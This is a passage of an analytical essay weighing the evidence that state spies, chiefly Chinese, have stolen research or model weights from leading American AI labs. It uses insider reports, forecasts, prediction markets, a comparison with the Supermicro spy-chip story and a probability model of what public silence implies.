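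Some of the brothers' other sources made more concrete claims. In an investigation that ran from 2022 to early 2024, lab insiders told them that state hackers were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies were probably reading everything. A former senior intelligence official said China had obtained unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws, one that could give users access to the weights of the company's best model and another that would have let any employee copy the weights out unnoticed. The researcher said managers knew of both flaws and left them unfixed for months.

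If the claim about weights is true, it is far more serious than anything publicly known. But insiders could know of regular thefts only if somebody had detected them, in which case security staff and managers at several companies would have known too. None of them has publicly described a specific case since. The "probably" in the joke suggests that at least some insiders were guessing. The claim about Google's research is easier to believe, because Linwei Ding also took unpublished Google work for China's benefit, but its only source is one unnamed person.

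Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, also treats direct theft as something China is already doing, alongside distillation and sabotage. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, more cautiously writes that Chinese intelligence services are "very likely targeting" the labs. The phishing emails sent to OpenAI's staff in 2024 support Arnold's claim but not Andreessen's, because they failed.

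### Forecasts

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired earlier that year, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether he was right, because a successful leak would look much the same to them as no leak.

He had worked at OpenAI, and his reasons were mostly practical: thousands of people had access to the most important secrets with almost no background checks, researchers talked at parties, and a Chinese company could simply hire someone who knew the methods. But he also noted that trading firms keep secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, so labs could presumably do the same. He thought China's government had probably not yet grasped how important advanced AI would become, and so was not making its most extreme efforts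 to steal AI secrets. If he was right, a large operation in 2023 or early 2024 is somewhat less likely.

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) forecasts that China will steal the weights of the most advanced American model in early 2027. Dean also assumes that about 0.5 per cent of the leading American lab's employees with privileged access to secrets were already leaking them (about five out of 1,000), and that this share rises to 1 per cent in 2026 (about 20 out of 2,000).

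Dean chose the 0.5 per cent to roughly match the share of spies among the top 1,000 people in the Manhattan Project. The comparison is reasonable but loose, because Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall helped the Soviet Union out of political conviction, and Chinese intelligence may find few such volunteers in San Francisco. It may use coercion instead, since Harris and Harris describe Chinese officials pressuring researchers through their relatives in China.

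Dean also reports that anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops showed a strong consensus that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. Attendees probably take the threat more seriously than most, but they also know more about the labs' defences.

Betting sites cover narrower questions. In May 2026, a market on Manifold, where users bet play money, gave a 41 per cent chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose a theft of weights by hackers before 2027. Two automated traders in this market gave lower estimates, of 18 and about 25 per cent. The reasoning behind one estimate was that a thief would have to succeed and take weights, not just code, and the lab would then have to announce it. No lab had announced such a theft by early December. On Metaculus, 14 forecasters in September gave a 7 per cent chance that someone would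 confirm by the end of the year that the AI agents in the Hugging Face break-in had copied out any of OpenAI's weights. The Manifold and Metaculus numbers could be low because thefts are rare or because nobody expects to hear about them.

None of these forecasts estimates the chance that an undisclosed theft of weights has already happened, and a betting site could hardly settle a bet on that. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*, but asked mainly about loss of control over AI, its use in warfare, and policy.

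### What companies and officials have said

The labs' public statements don't rule out that spies have got in. When OpenAI tightened its security in 2025, it said it was not responding to a specific incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models*. By then the company had known about the theft from its staff forum for two years, so the statement evidently didn't mean that there had been no incidents. Anthropic's assurance that nobody took weights in the Mythos case covers only that case. In 2024, Google DeepMind responded to Gladstone's findings by telling The Washington Times that it takes security seriously.

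Dario Amodei has come closest to agreeing with the critics. In March 2025 he told an audience that people were surely trying to steal the labs' algorithmic secrets and that "they may be succeeding", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. He was asking for more government help against this risk, which gave him a reason to stress it. But a chief executive gains little from suggesting that his own company's secrets may be leaking, so the remark deserves some weight.

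American officials haven't publicly backed the claim that the labs are penetrated. The State Department, which had worked with Gladstone on its investigation, said the firm's assessment didn't explicitly represent the government's views. The White House memo of April 2026 concerned distillation, as CNAS notes, not break-ins. The former officials who criticised the labs in December 2026 spoke of weak defences, not a known theft. But officials who had learned of a theft through secret intelligence might have said the same things, just as officials long kept silent about Venona.

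### The Supermicro story

The public has had to judge an alarming claim from unnamed sources before. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had planted tiny spy chips on circuit boards made for Supermicro, an American maker of widely used servers. According to the story, the chips had reached almost 30 companies, and Apple and Amazon had found them in 2015 and told the American authorities. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed people.

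Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in unusual detail. Apple said it had never found malicious chips in any server, and repeated its denial in a letter to Congress. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro then hired an outside firm, which tested samples of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer story in 2021, based on accounts from more than 50 people, a few of them named, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

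The best reason to doubt the story is that no one has produced one of the chips. If they were on boards at almost 30 companies, an engineer could have photographed and X-rayed one, and many people had a motive to look after 2018. The denials by Apple and Amazon also count for more than usual, because both are listed companies and lying to investors and Congress about something so specific would have been very risky. The claim that Apple and Amazon found such chips is probably wrong, though this doesn't rule out that Chinese spies tampered with a Supermicro product.

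If most of the seventeen sources heard about the chips in the same briefing, together they are little better evidence than one source. The strength of their account depends on how many saw the evidence themselves. Gladstone's hundred interviews raise the same problem. The former OpenAI researcher described specific flaws, which OpenAI could check, while the former defence official gave only a general judgement.

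A story from unnamed sources can still be right. Two unnamed people told the New York Times about the theft from OpenAI's forum, and OpenAI then effectively confirmed it. The Financial Times also relied on two unnamed people for the security ratings it reported, but that claim is fairly easy to believe because it is modest and close to Anthropic's own account of its defences.

The lack of physical evidence counts against the Supermicro story, which alleged that chips were planted on circuit boards. It is weaker evidence against the theft of AI research, because copying a document leaves no hardware to find. The labs' replies are also too general to be proven false. The claim that China has the labs' secrets therefore remains neither confirmed nor seriously tested.

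### What silence is worth

Suppose a lab has been compromised. Let *d* be the chance that somebody detects the compromise, and *a* the chance that somebody then makes it public. The public hears of it with probability *d* × *a* and hears nothing with probability 1 − *d* × *a*. If the lab has not been compromised, the public is certain to hear nothing, ignoring false reports.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 200 labs have suffered a compromise, that *d* is 0.5 and that *a* is 0.2. The public then hears about ten of the 100. Of the 190 labs with no reported compromise, 90 have had one. That is 47 per cent, so the absence of a report barely lowers the initial probability of 50 per cent.

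If *d* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.8, the public learns of 72 of the 100 compromises. Only 28 of the remaining 128 labs, or 22 per cent, have had one. In this case, the lack of a reported compromise at a lab is decent evidence that none has occurred, though far from proof.

If *p* is the probability before taking silence into account, the probability afterwards is *p*(1 − *da*) / (*p*(1 − *da*) + 1 − *p*).

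| Probability before | After silence, with *d* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.2 | After silence, with *d* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 3% |
| 50% | 47% | 22% |
| 90% | 89% | 72% |

Exposed spying campaigns suggest that *a* is about 0.1 for organisations that discover a state-backed spy. If *d* is 0.5, a lack of public reports would lower a 50 per cent chance of a compromise only to 49 per cent. For a break-in last month, *a* would be even lower because the news has had little time to get out.

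The lack of public reports is better evidence against frequent thefts than against a single one. If each theft independently has a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, a single theft would stay secret 90 per cent of the time, but 20 thefts would all stay secret only about 12 per cent of the time. This counts against the claim, which insiders made to Gladstone, that states were regularly stealing model weights.

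It counts even more against the nightly downloads Andreessen described. About 1,000 nights have passed since he wrote. If a lab had only a one in 1,000 chance each night of noticing a download, it would have a 37 per cent chance of missing every download. The chance that five labs all missed every download would be under 1 per cent. A lab that noticed might have kept quiet, but it would presumably have cut off the intruder.

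### Where the starting figure comes from

In the table, the result depends heavily on the probability of a compromise before accounting for the lack of a public report, especially when *d* and *a* are low. That probability has to be estimated from how often attackers try and how often they succeed.

If a state makes ten independent attempts on a lab, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10). Ten attempts is a plausible number. RAND's scale, as Dean summarises it, puts standard operations by leading intelligence services at more than 100 a year worldwide. If 3 per cent of those targeted the leading labs, there would have been about 12 attempts since the start of 2023, spread over several companies.

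The 65 per cent figure assumes that the attempts are independent, but they aren't, because they all meet the same defences. Suppose the lab is equally likely to be well defended, so that each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, or badly defended, so that each has an 18 per cent chance. The average is still 10 per cent, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds falls to 52 per cent. In the extreme case, where one failure means that all ten fail, the chance is only 10 per cent.

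Attackers also learn from failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. A group whose phishing emails fail may try a supplier next, with a better idea of how the lab works. The labs' risks are connected too, since one tampered software package reached both OpenAI and Mistral in May 2026. Treating those risks as independent would therefore tend to overstate the chance that at least one lab has been compromised.

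The 10 per cent chance per attempt is also a guess. RAND (2024) estimated that the most capable states would have a more than 80 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a lab's models, compared with less than 20 per cent for an amateur. But exploiting such a flaw is only one kind of attack, and a complete theft may take several steps. If a theft took four independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, it would have only a 41 per cent chance of succeeding.

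The estimated chance that a lab employs at least one spy depends heavily on the assumed rate of spies among its staff. If the risks were independent, a lab with 1,000 privileged employees would have a more than 99 per cent chance of employing at least one spy at Dean's rate of 0.5 per cent, but only about a 5 per cent chance at a rate a hundred times lower. Nobody outside the intelligence services, and perhaps nobody inside them, knows which rate is closer to the truth.

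### A foothold, secrets and weights

The calculation gives different answers for a foothold, stolen secrets and stolen weights.

Intruders have reached OpenAI's staff forum, two of its employees' devices and its private code, and outsiders have used Anthropic's Mythos through contractors' access to the company's models. The initial estimate of the probability of at least one more foothold at some leading lab should therefore be high, since attackers need only one infected laptop or borrowed login out of many thousands. Such an intrusion may be too brief or minor for the lab to detect, and the lab would often have no duty to announce it. Attackers have very likely gained a foothold at one or more leading labs without the public knowing. It is less certain, but still more likely than not, that a state was behind at least one such intrusion.

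Stealing secrets requires somewhat more, because the intruder has to reach the right document or person. RAND identified 44 ways to attack algorithmic insights, and concluded that they are harder to protect than weights because they are widely distributed inside a lab. It also thought that most leading labs might already have many of the basic defences, so such thefts are not inevitable. The OpenAI forum and Ding's files show that secrets have left two of the leading labs. A further theft could easily go undetected, and a lab that did detect one would have little reason to announce it. It is more likely than not that some valuable secrets have been stolen from at least one lab without the public knowing. It is much less likely that one state has all the secrets of every lab.

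A theft of weights is less likely to begin with than a theft of research, and the lack of public reports is stronger evidence that none has happened. The labs guard weights more closely, so a thief would have to succeed at more steps and would usually need longer. In Dean's scenario, the US government finds out about the theft within a month. Chinese companies' heavy use of distillation is also evidence that they, at least, don't have recent American weights. A state could still have stolen weights and kept them to itself, particularly in earlier years, when defences were weaker. But an undisclosed theft of a leading model's weights is probably less likely than not, and no public evidence supports a precise figure.

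### Whether this reasoning could prove anything

A sceptic might object that this method could be used to support a claim about any hidden event, since a cover-up would explain the lack of evidence. For example, someone could claim that a secret tunnel runs from a foreign consulate to OpenAI's offices, and dismiss every doubt by saying that the diggers left no traces.

In the formula, however, silence never raises a probability. The probability stays the same if *d* or *a* is zero and falls otherwise. A one in a million chance that the tunnel exists is still at most one in a million after years of silence. The probability of a compromise at the labs starts much higher because similar intrusions have happened many times, at Google in 2009, at Microsoft in 2023 and at the labs themselves, while nobody has a comparable list of tunnels.

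The objection does apply to people who count every response from a lab as confirmation. If they take both denial and silence as signs that the lab is hiding something, and an announcement as a sign that worse is to come, no evidence could lower their estimate.

New evidence must be able to lower the estimate. Suppose independent investigators searched a lab's logs and interviewed its staff, with an 80 per cent chance of finding any past compromise. If they found nothing, the 47 per cent in the first example would fall to about 15 per cent. If they had logs for only the last 90 days, they would have little chance of finding a theft from 2023, and the estimate for that year should hardly change.
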